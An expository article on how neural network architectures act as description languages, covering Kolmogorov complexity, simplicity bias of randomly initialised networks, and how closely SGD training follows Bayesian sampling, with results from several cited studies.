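# Neural Network Architectures as Description Languages: Which Functions They Treat as Simple

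## How an architecture can act as a description language

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of small processing units. In the simplest design, each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the total. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The architecture is the pattern of connections between the units and the operation each unit performs. Engineers choose it before training begins, and training does not change it.

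A network's parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. It works much as a programming language does when it turns the text of a program into behaviour, with the architecture corresponding to the language and the weights to the program. Programming languages differ in which programs they make short. Sorting a list, for example, takes one word in Python and many lines in machine code. Architectures likewise differ in which functions they make simple, but researchers have to find out which ones by proof or experiment. In this broad sense, a description language is any scheme that assigns each function a level of complexity. According to the natural abstractions hypothesis, differently built learners should come to use the same concepts. Whether they should depends partly on how much architectures differ in the functions they make simple.

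### Why a learner needs a bias

Boolean functions, which map n bits to one bit, are the easiest functions to count. With three bits there are eight inputs, and a function can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions. With n bits there are 2^(2^n) functions.

Suppose a learner has seen the correct output on five of the eight inputs. Eight functions still fit. On any unseen input, four of them give 1 and four give 0, so the examples provide no reason to guess either way. This is a small case of the No Free Lunch argument, which Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state for any finite case in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With N possible inputs and k possible outputs, k^(N−m) functions remain after m inputs have been observed, and k^(N−m−1) of them give each output at any unobserved input.

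One example uses functions on the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps round at 19. A learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations. Most people would guess f(x) = x and answer 0, but x^3 − 4x^2 − 6x + 9 also fits and gives 9. The size of the family each function comes from does not favour the straight line, because there are 361 straight lines and also 361 functions of the form x^3 − 4x^2 + ax + b. Preferring low-degree polynomials would settle this case, but that rule does badly when the true function rounds x down to a multiple of ten, even though a programmer can write that function in a few symbols.

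Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. It cannot come only from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting argument to sequences of problems. However many problems a learner has fully solved, each function comes next in equally many of the possible sequences that begin with those problems, so learning which bias works also requires a bias.

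The count treats all functions alike, but some may be more likely to arise in practice. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure and that neural networks suit that structure. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that No Free Lunch results depend on how one defines the learning problem and success, and that they don't hold under weak enough definitions. Both points limit what the theorems imply for practice, but neither gives a learner a way to choose between two functions that fit equally well. If networks do have a bias that suits real problems, researchers still have to identify it.

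### Every preference is also a code

A bias can be written as a prior, which assigns each function f a probability P(f) before any data arrive. A network with a stated distribution over its weights defines such a prior, where P(f) is the long-run share of random weight draws for which the network computes f.

A prior over functions is interchangeable with a code for them. For example, four functions with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can be given the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends in a stream of bits. The codewords are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, and each length equals −log2 P(f). Grünwald calls this correspondence the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Any prior yields such a code if the lengths are rounded up to whole bits. Conversely, a code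 of this kind with lengths L(f) exists exactly when the sum of 2^(−L(f)) over all functions is at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), so the terms 2^(−L(f)) can serve as probabilities. A function that one random network in a thousand computes has a description of about 10 bits, and a function that one in a million computes has a description of about 20.

For a learner with no bias, all 256 functions of three bits are equally probable, so each has an 8-bit codeword, the same length as its truth table (the list of its outputs on the eight inputs). Giving some functions shorter codewords forces others to have longer ones. By the Kraft inequality, at most 16 of the 256 can have codewords of four bits or fewer, whatever the language.

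Because any prior defines a code, any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity, as Ebtekar and colleagues remark. Sterkenburg notes that simplicity is relative to a description-length function just as probability is relative to a probability distribution. If "simple" means "short under −log2 P(f)", the sentence "this network prefers simple functions" is true by definition and can't be tested. It becomes an empirical claim only when the measure of simplicity is defined independently of P, such as the length of a logical formula or the size of a compressed file.

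### Kolmogorov complexity and its constant

The most general outside measure is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer or programming language that can run any program that any other can. Grünwald's example is a 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001, which has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the string, because at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than k bits shorter than the string. No algorithm can compute K for every input, so experiments have to use substitutes.

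The measure looks as if it depends on the choice of machine. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, bounds that dependence. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V that runs on U, which exists because U is universal. Putting that interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the machines exchanged. The constant c depends on the two machines and not on x, so it hardly matters for long objects. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's illustration that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is for practical purposes unique.

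The truth table of a three-bit Boolean function has only 8 bits, and an interpreter for a realistic language needs far more, so the theorem allows K_U and K_V to rank such functions in opposite orders. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that for any two strings one can build a universal machine that reverses their order, by putting a long program inside the machine and having a very short input run it. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, extends this to any finite set of hypotheses, which a suitable universal language can put in any order, even after any finite amount of data. Sterkenburg attributes the difficulty to the order in which the machines and the string are chosen. If two machines are fixed first, their complexities per bit converge as the string gets longer, but if the string is fixed first, the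 machines can be chosen to make the gap any size.

Machines with secret programs inside them are arguably contrived, and more natural description languages might agree on which strings are simple. To test for such agreement, Delahaye and Zenil ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, along with the 256 elementary cellular automata (rows of cells that update by a rule on their neighbours), and compared how often each kind of system produced each three-bit string. Once they grouped strings that are reversals or complements of each other, the two frequency rankings matched. This is only mild support, because the grouping leaves three classes, and two unrelated rankings of three items match one time in six. Ebtekar and colleagues instead give the machine access to everything the observer already knows, so that a short program can call any language the observer is familiar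 with, and the choice of language becomes a choice of background information.

A more basic obstacle for neural networks is that the theorem requires both languages to be universal, because its proof uses an interpreter. A feedforward network with fixed wiring and n inputs runs through its layers once and stops, so it cannot run an arbitrary program and is not universal. Logical formulas and circuits are not universal either. Between languages of this kind, no constant is guaranteed to bound the difference in description length for all n, and in some cases the difference grows without limit.

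### Majority and parity on three bits

Two functions of three bits are enough to show that a ranking can reverse. Majority outputs 1 when at least two of the bits are 1, and parity outputs 1 when an odd number are.

The first language is disjunctive normal form, or DNF, which writes a function as an OR of ANDs. We measure the length of a DNF by its number of literals, where a literal is one appearance of a variable or its negation. The shortest DNF for majority is (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3) OR (x2 AND x3), which has six literals. A term with only one literal would wrongly accept an input with a single 1, and a term that accepted two of the inputs 110, 101 and 011 could have only one literal, so each of these inputs needs its own term of at least two literals. Parity needs twelve literals. It is 1 on 100, 010, 001 and 111, and each of these inputs needs its own term of three literals, because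 a term that left out a variable would accept some input and also that input with the variable flipped, which has the opposite parity.

We can also build the same functions from gates with two inputs, where XOR outputs 1 if its inputs differ and AND outputs 1 if both are 1, and measure a function's complexity by the number of gates it needs. Parity is x1 XOR x2 XOR x3, which takes two gates. *The Role of Multiplicative Complexity in Compiling Low T-count Oracle Circuits* (Meuli, Soeken and colleagues, 2019) gives a four-gate circuit for majority, which computes a = x1 XOR x2, b = x2 XOR x3 and c = a AND b, then outputs x2 XOR c. Two gates are not enough. They have four input slots in total, and the output of one gate fills one of them, which leaves one slot per variable. Two of the variables would then affect the output only through a single bit, but majority depends on whether those two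 contain no 1s, one or two, which one bit cannot encode. A longer check of the same sort rules out three gates.

A single unit of a neural network makes a third language. It outputs 1 when w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3 exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. One unit can compute majority, with all weights 1 and t = 1.5, but no choice of weights and threshold computes parity. When x3 = 0, parity is 1 if exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, which requires w1 > t and w2 > t. It is 0 if neither or both are 1, which requires t ≥ 0 and w1 + w2 ≤ t. But w1 > t and w2 > t give w1 + w2 > 2t ≥ t, which contradicts w1 + w2 ≤ t.

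| | DNF | XOR and AND gates | One threshold unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 6 literals | 4 gates | 1 unit |
| Parity | 12 literals | 2 gates | impossible |

Literals and gates are different units, so only the order within a column is meaningful. That order reverses between DNF and gates, and the two measures diverge further on parity as inputs are added. A DNF for the parity of n bits needs at least 2^(n−1) terms, each with n literals. Both facts were already known, and *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of them. *Simplifier* (2025), a paper on shrinking circuits, gives the gate count as n − 1. At 20 bits, parity therefore needs more than ten million literals as a DNF, compared with 19 gates as a circuit.

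Unlike formulas, circuits can also reuse an intermediate result. Computing the parity and majority of three bits takes six gates if each has its own circuit. *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* (Kulikov, Pechenev and Slezkin, 2021) shows an optimal circuit that computes both with five. Networks can share hidden units in the same way, so the number of extra units a function needs depends on what the network already computes.

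### Three different costs

"Cheap for this architecture" can mean three things, and results about one of them often appear as if they were results about another.

A function's complexity under an architecture is the size of the smallest network of that type that computes it, counted in units, layers or weights. Most theorems that compare architectures are about this size. It is exactly defined but hard to calculate, even for plain circuits. Kulikov and colleagues reported that solvers could determine in seconds whether a circuit of up to six gates computes a given function, but that 7 to 12 gates sometimes took days and 13 or more were out of reach. The size of the smallest network also doesn't explain much about learning by itself. Universal approximation theorems show that large enough networks can approximate essentially any function, but Ebtekar and colleagues observe that histograms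 can too.

The probability of a function under random weights, P(f), depends on how many settings of the weights compute f, and −log2 P(f) converts this probability into a description length in bits. This length can be large even when a small network can compute f. For example, consider a function of 100 bits that outputs 1 on only one string. If bits are written as −1 and +1, a single threshold unit computes this function when its weights equal that string and its threshold is 99. If the weights are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero, all 2^100 such functions are equally probable, because reversing the signs of some weights turns one into another. Each therefore has a probability of at most 2^−100 and a description length of at least 100 bits.

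The difficulty of finding a function by training is measured by how many examples and steps a particular procedure needs. The usual procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It cannot train a unit with a hard step, because a tiny change in a weight almost never changes the output. Replacing the step with a steep smooth curve makes training possible. The unit still computes nearly the same functions from nearly the same weights, so the first two measures barely change. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open how closely the results of training follow P(f) in networks of practical size.

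## Why randomly chosen weights mostly give simple functions

For a small network, researchers can estimate P(f), the probability that a network with random weights computes f, by drawing all the weights at random many times. For each draw, they run the network on all 2^n inputs and record its truth table as a string of 2^n bits. The estimate of P(f) is the share of draws that produce the string for f. The network is not trained, so any bias toward particular functions comes from the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

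Suppose a single threshold unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when w1x1 + w2x2 > 0 and 0 otherwise. Its weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on zero. The input 00 always gives 0. In a quarter of draws both weights are positive, so the other three inputs give 1 and the unit computes OR. In another quarter both are negative and the output is always 0. In the remaining half the signs differ, and the output on 11 depends on which weight has the larger magnitude. These draws divide equally among x1, x2, "x1 AND NOT x2" and "x2 AND NOT x1". Two functions have probability 1/4, four have probability 1/8, and the unit cannot compute the other ten of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs.

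Each function occupies a region in the space of possible weights, and its probability is the size of that region. Whether the network computes OR or the constant 0 depends only on the signs of the weights. The other four functions also depend on which weight is larger in absolute value, which halves their regions. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, suggest that complex functions in general also typically place more conditions on the weights and so occupy smaller regions.

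### The exact result for one unit

The same paper contains a theorem about a threshold unit with n inputs of 0 or 1 and a threshold fixed at zero. The weights can come from any distribution that stays the same when the sign of any weight flips. Let t be the number of input combinations, out of 2^n, for which the unit outputs 1. Then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability exactly 2^(−n).

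To prove it, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues fix the sizes of the weights and vary only their signs. The 2^n sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different value of t. Since t has only 2^n possible values, each value comes from exactly one pattern. With two inputs, for example, two positive weights give t = 3, two negative weights give t = 0, and the two mixed patterns give t = 1 and t = 2.

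Far fewer functions have extreme values of t than intermediate ones, so each function at the extremes gets a larger share of the probability. Only one function has t = 0, and the unit can compute only n functions with t = 1. With seven inputs, the constant function 0 therefore has probability 1/128, and the functions with t = 1 have an average probability of 1/896. If all 2^128 functions of seven bits were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39).

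Choosing a network's weights at random creates a bias towards functions with low entropy. The entropy of a Boolean function is −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs on which it outputs 1. It is 0 for a constant function and reaches its maximum of 1 when the function outputs 1 on exactly half of the inputs.

Low entropy is different from low Kolmogorov complexity. A function that outputs 1 on only a few inputs has low entropy, and it also has a short description because we can list those inputs. But a function with a short description can have any entropy. Parity and the function that copies x1 each output 1 on exactly half of the inputs, so both have maximum entropy, although very short programs compute them. About 7% of all seven-bit functions split their outputs evenly, and nearly all of those have no short description. A bias towards low entropy alone would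 not favour parity over any of them.

Random weights produce some functions more often than others with the same t. When Mingard, Skalse and colleagues sampled weights for a unit with seven inputs, the most probable functions with t = 64 were the seven that copy a single input. This bias was weaker when the weights came from a uniform distribution than from a Gaussian, whereas the theorem about t holds for both.

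Adding layers strengthens the entropy bias in networks of ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For infinitely wide networks without threshold terms, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that an extra ReLU layer never raises the average entropy. With enough layers, the two constant functions have almost all the probability. They found one exception, when inputs are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. A single unit with its threshold at zero then gives opposite outputs on opposite inputs, so t is always half. This effect fades quickly as the number of layers grows.

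### Seven-bit functions in a larger network

A single unit can compute only a small fraction of all Boolean functions, so its bias towards simple functions might come from what it cannot express. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network that they checked could express almost all of the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs. It had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output.

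Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion sets of weights. Some functions came up again and again, although the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in a billion billion if all functions were equally likely. When they ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the frequencies fitted a Zipf law with no adjustable constants, in which the function at rank r has probability 1/(r ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r).

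If the law holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities much below 10^(−10). Rare functions also distort the measured part, because a function that appears once in 10^8 draws gets an estimated probability of 10^(−8) even if its true probability is far lower. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore left such functions out of their plots.

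The researchers measured the complexity of each truth table with Lempel-Ziv compression. This method cuts a string into words, each the shortest stretch that has not appeared earlier, so a repetitive string yields few words. For a 128-bit string, the complexity is 7 bits times the number of words, averaged over the string and its reverse. Constant strings have a complexity of 7 bits. All the high-probability functions had low complexity on this measure. Probability also fell as the shortest Boolean expression the researchers could find got longer, and with increases in two measures of how often flipping input bits changes the output. Different weight distributions gave nearly the same curve.

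### The bound and its conditions

The theory behind these experiments starts from the coding theorem. Suppose we feed random bits as a program to a universal machine on which no program is the beginning of another. The shortest program for an output x has K(x) bits, and random bits match it with probability 2^(−K(x)), so x appears at least that often. Levin proved that longer programs for x raise its probability by at most a constant factor:

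2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c).

A feedforward network isn't a universal machine, so this theorem does not apply to it directly. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result for any computable map from a finite set of inputs to a set of outputs. Running the map on every input gives the probability of each output, and these probabilities can be used to build a code in which x has a codeword of about −log2 P(x) bits. A program for the map, the number of inputs and the codeword together identify x, so K(x) is at most −log2 P(x) plus the bits needed to specify the map and the number of inputs. If the map has a short description, this sets an upper limit on P(x) that depends mostly on K(x).

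K is uncomputable, so Dingle and colleagues replaced it with an estimate such as Lempel-Ziv complexity and allowed for two constants. For a network, the random weights are the map's input and the function f is its output, which gives

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

where K(f) now stands for the estimate, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The relation is approximate. The proof covers true Kolmogorov complexity in the limit of long outputs, and experiments support the version with estimates.

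Dingle and colleagues set five conditions on the map. It must be nonlinear and have a short description compared with its outputs, many outputs, and far more inputs than outputs. It also must not mostly produce pseudorandom strings such as the digits of π, which have short programs but which compression algorithms can't shorten.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks meet these conditions. The length of the description of the procedure "fill in the weights and evaluate the network on every input" grows roughly as the logarithm of n, whereas a typical truth table needs 2^n bits. Many weight settings give the same function. They regard the last condition as the least understood, and support it by observing that no function in the samples had both high probability and high complexity.

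Dingle and colleagues tested a map that shows why the first condition matters. They multiplied random binary vectors by a fixed 32 × 32 matrix, whose entries were randomly chosen to be −1 or +1, and applied a threshold to each result. Some outputs were far more common than others, but their frequency was unrelated to their complexity, because the 1,024 arbitrary entries determined which outputs were common. When each row was instead a shifted copy of one simple row, frequency and complexity were related again. An architecture with a long list of arbitrary constants built into its wiring could likewise favour complex functions.

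The bound also doesn't prove that networks have a bias, as Mingard, Skalse and colleagues point out. Its lowest value is about one divided by the number of possible outputs, so a network that computed every function equally often would satisfy it too. Evidence for a bias must come from theorems about particular networks or from counting how often each function appears. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) still treats it as an open question which systems show the bias.

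### Simple functions that random weights rarely produce

The coding theorem bounds P(x) from above and below, but the bound for networks is only an upper one, so complex functions must be improbable but simple functions need not be probable. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, report that non-universal maps commonly have simple outputs whose probability is far below the bound. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) even treats an abundance of such outputs as a signature of simplicity bias.

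In the previous section's example, with bits written as −1 and +1, symmetric weights made all 2^100 functions that output 1 on exactly one 100-bit string equally probable. One of them is AND, which outputs 1 only when every bit is +1 and has a very short program. Most of the others detect a patternless string and need about 100 bits to describe. Deeper fully connected networks have the same symmetry if their first-layer weights are independent and symmetric, because flipping an input bit has the same effect as flipping the signs of all the weights attached to it. P(f) therefore cannot follow K(f) exactly in these networks, at any depth.

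Simple functions are few, so those with probabilities far below the bound can account for only a small part of the total probability. Dingle and colleagues therefore expect the bound to be close to the true probability for most random draws, even if it is loose for many outputs.

Lempel-Ziv complexity also introduces errors because it depends on the order in which the truth table lists the inputs. In numerical order, copying x1 gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, while copying x4 gives alternating blocks of eight zeros and eight ones. The second string takes one more Lempel-Ziv word, which adds 7 bits. Yet a fully connected network with independent, identically distributed weights computes both functions equally often, because its inputs are interchangeable. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the effect negligible when the order follows a simple rule, but a scrambled order would make both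 strings look patternless.

Counting is also practical only for small inputs. Ten input bits give 2^1024 possible functions, and even at seven bits, repeated draws reveal only the most probable ones. For a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, Valle Pérez and colleagues considered only the labels it gave to 1,000 photographs when its weights were random. They estimated each labelling's probability with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates very wide networks, and measured its complexity by how many images would change label if altered slightly. More complex labellings were again less probable, but this result depends on the approximation and on a different complexity measure from the one used in the main seven-bit experiments.

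### How strong the bias has to be

A preference for simple functions may still be too weak to help a learner, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. There are about 2^K functions with complexity K, since there are 2^K bit strings of that length to describe them. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−K), the functions at level K have a total probability proportional to

2^K × 2^(−K) = 1,

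which is the same at every level.

The Zipf law has the same property. The functions ranked from r to 2r have a total probability of about 1/128 for any large r, so each extra bit of description length accounts for an equal share of the draws. Random weights therefore produce functions spread about evenly over the levels of complexity, and the very simplest functions do not make up most of the draws. The functions drawn are mostly simple compared with functions picked uniformly, about half of which are at the highest level under an ideal compressor.

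If the bias is slightly weaker, with P(f) proportional to 2^(−αK) for α below 1, the total probability at level K grows as 2^((1−α)K). With α = 0.8, the functions at level 100 are together about a million times as probable as those at level 0, even though each one is far less probable than any function at level 0.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this difference affects learning. Earlier studies could show that networks had a simplicity bias and generalised well, but they could not vary the bias to test whether it caused the good generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues sampled 10^8 sets of weights for a network with seven inputs and 10 layers of width 40, using Gaussians with standard deviations between 1 and 8. The network's units applied tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1.

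As the spread of the random weights grows, a deep tanh network moves from an ordered regime to a chaotic one. In the ordered regime, the activity produced by two different inputs becomes more similar with each layer, so both tend to get the same output. In the chaotic regime, even small differences persist or grow, so neighbouring inputs often get different outputs. With a spread of 1, total probability was nearly equal across complexity levels. With a spread of 8, complex functions had most of the total probability. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but that advantage was too small to offset the number of complex ones.

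The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random scored no better than chance. On simple targets, networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a spread of 8. The networks with a spread of 1 typically learned functions simpler than the target, while those with a spread of 8 typically learned more complex ones. The gap in errors narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both groups did badly on the most complex targets.

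In another test, Mingard, Rees and colleagues discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. Once the limit was high enough to include the target, raising it further barely affected the networks with a spread of 1, but the random learner's errors grew in proportion to the limit. For this target, 10,000 samples gave no solutions above a complexity of about 70 with a spread of 1, and none below about 70 with a spread of 8.

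These results make it much more likely that the bias itself improves generalisation. They don't fully isolate its effect, because larger starting weights can also change how training proceeds. Whether trained networks follow P(f) is a separate question. Errors also increased with the spread of the starting weights and the number of layers in fully connected tanh networks trained on the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), although Mingard, Rees and colleagues could not count functions in networks of that size.

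The experiments also do not show whether a bias stronger than 2^(−K) would work better, because the researchers could not increase the bias much. They expect that too strong a bias would make complex targets hard to learn.

### Which components produce the bias

The weight spread matters for tanh units but hardly matters for ReLU units, so the bias depends on details of the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many such details in untrained networks. Most of their networks took two real numbers as input and gave one as output, so evaluating a network on a regular grid turned its function into a greyscale image. They measured an image's complexity by the average frequency of the waves needed to build it, the average order of the polynomials needed to build it, and its size after Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

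| Component | Complexity of functions from random weights |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low at every depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish and SELU units (variants of ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine units | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling a layer's totals to a standard mean and spread) | No longer depends on weight size |
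| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | Low at every depth, for all the units tested |
| Gating (multiplying two sets of signals together) | Rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |
| More units per layer | No effect |

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so doubling every weight in a ReLU network without threshold terms rescales the output without changing the function's shape. Tanh is almost a straight line over a narrow range of inputs and almost a step over a wide one, so larger weights produce sharper bends, and each further layer bends the result again. Residual connections counteract this by letting signals bypass layers.

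The type of unit also explains why depth has opposite effects in different experiments. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that, in ReLU networks with seven-bit inputs and two or more hidden layers, adding layers shifted the distribution towards simpler functions. In the tanh networks of Mingard, Rees and colleagues, adding layers took the network further into the chaotic regime.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It adds sine waves of fixed frequencies, and its weights set only the strength and position of each wave. Random weights give all frequencies equal strength on average, so the network's images look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity. Not all neural networks therefore have a simplicity bias, and the bias can disappear when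 the weights describe functions in a different way.

Larger architectures showed similar effects. Teney and colleagues generated 100-token sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and averaged their Lempel-Ziv complexity over 1,000 sets of random weights. The standard version, which uses GELU units, produced fairly repetitive sequences. Replacing GELU with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex.

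A bias towards simplicity only helps when the target is simple. Teney and colleagues trained networks to take a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and decide whether the remainder of their sum after division by M fell in the lower part of its range. With a smaller M, the answer changes more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks solved the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they could fit the training examples perfectly and still failed on new ones. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units solved all three versions when the input to each unit was multiplied by a suitable constant, which had to be larger for the harder versions.

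A simplicity bias can also lead a network to learn the wrong feature. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of digits beside a coloured band, where both the digit and the colour predicted the answer. Networks with the strongest bias towards simple functions relied on the colour. Networks with an intermediate bias used the digit most accurately, and networks whose random weights gave more complex functions were less accurate.

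However, the level of complexity does not fully determine what a network can learn. In the arithmetic task, some types of unit failed at every setting of the constant. Each type of unit also produced distinctive patterns that none of the three measures captured in the greyscale images.

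## What gradient training adds to the starting bias

Suppose we draw random weights again and again and keep only the draws that fit every example in a training set S. A function f that fits S then appears with probability

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule for error-free data. P(S) is the same for every function, so if f was a thousand times as probable as g before the data arrived, it still is afterwards.

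Almost every random draw of weights fails to fit the data, so engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at each step. Let P_SGD(f|S) be the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, arrives at f. If this equals P_B(f|S), training adds no bias beyond requiring the function to fit the data.

### How closely SGD follows random draws

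Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated both probabilities in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell even from odd digits using 10,000 MNIST images. The researchers counted two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were about 10^30 possible functions.

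To estimate P_SGD, they trained the network a million times from fresh random weights, stopping each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each labelling of the test images appeared. To estimate P_B, they drew a million labellings from the Gaussian process that approximates a very wide network of this kind, because practically no random draw of weights would fit 10,000 images.

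The trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the Gaussian process 1.61%. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of each sample, and each one's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under the Gaussian process. The researchers also found a correlation between the two probabilities for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for four other optimisers.

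The 913 matches are not independent evidence. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a labelling is close to a product of 100 probabilities, one per image. Two methods that give uncertain predictions on the same few digits will therefore agree on many labellings.

The match was much worse when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The trained networks then had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Labellings that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs. The researchers attribute this to noisy labels making the probabilities of the remaining functions less unequal, so that other influences on training can have more effect.

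Training settings had smaller effects. With the optimiser Adam and a common loss (the error score that training reduces), raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Making each step four times as large then lowered it to 2.14%. With a different loss, larger batches reduced the error.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison for seven-bit functions in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the study that varied the spread of tanh weights. For each complexity K, they multiplied the probability that random weights give a function of that complexity by the average chance that such a function fits the training set. The product predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that SGD found, even for the networks whose starting weights favoured complex functions.

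One explanation for the agreement is that a function with a large volume of weights also tends to attract a large share of starting points. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) argued that the regions around good solutions are so much larger than those around bad ones that a random start almost always falls in a good one. Another explanation relies on the noise from random batches. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample weights in the Bayesian proportions if this noise had the right overall level and were equally strong in all directions and at all points, but in real networks its strength varies. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues also stopped most runs as soon as the network fit the data, probably too early for such a process to settle, so their results favour the explanation based on volume.

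### Networks found by random search

A more direct test is to draw random weights for a real network until one draw fits the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, called this "guess and check" and found that it reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's on very small training sets. Teney and colleagues could reproduce the result with a different loss, but not with their network that has no preference among frequencies. This suggests that the good accuracy comes from the architecture.

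Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that the comparison had disadvantaged SGD. They used 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks with each method. With the starting weights Chiang and colleagues used, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check reached 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network labels the training images correctly, and training almost stops. Changing the scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because it only rescales a ReLU network's outputs. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, accuracy improved in almost every case.

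In this experiment, SGD made less than a quarter as many errors as random search, but in the experiment with 10,000 images it made slightly more than the Gaussian process. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that the agreement became much tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Peleg and Hein also trained for a fixed 60 passes through the data, which lets SGD keep moving the boundary between the classes away from the examples after fitting them.

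Widening the networks improved SGD's accuracy but barely changed that of guess and check, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same, which suggests that the architecture caused the decline. These results come from training sets of at most a few dozen images and don't hold for every model. In matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, random search provably gets worse with width and better with depth.

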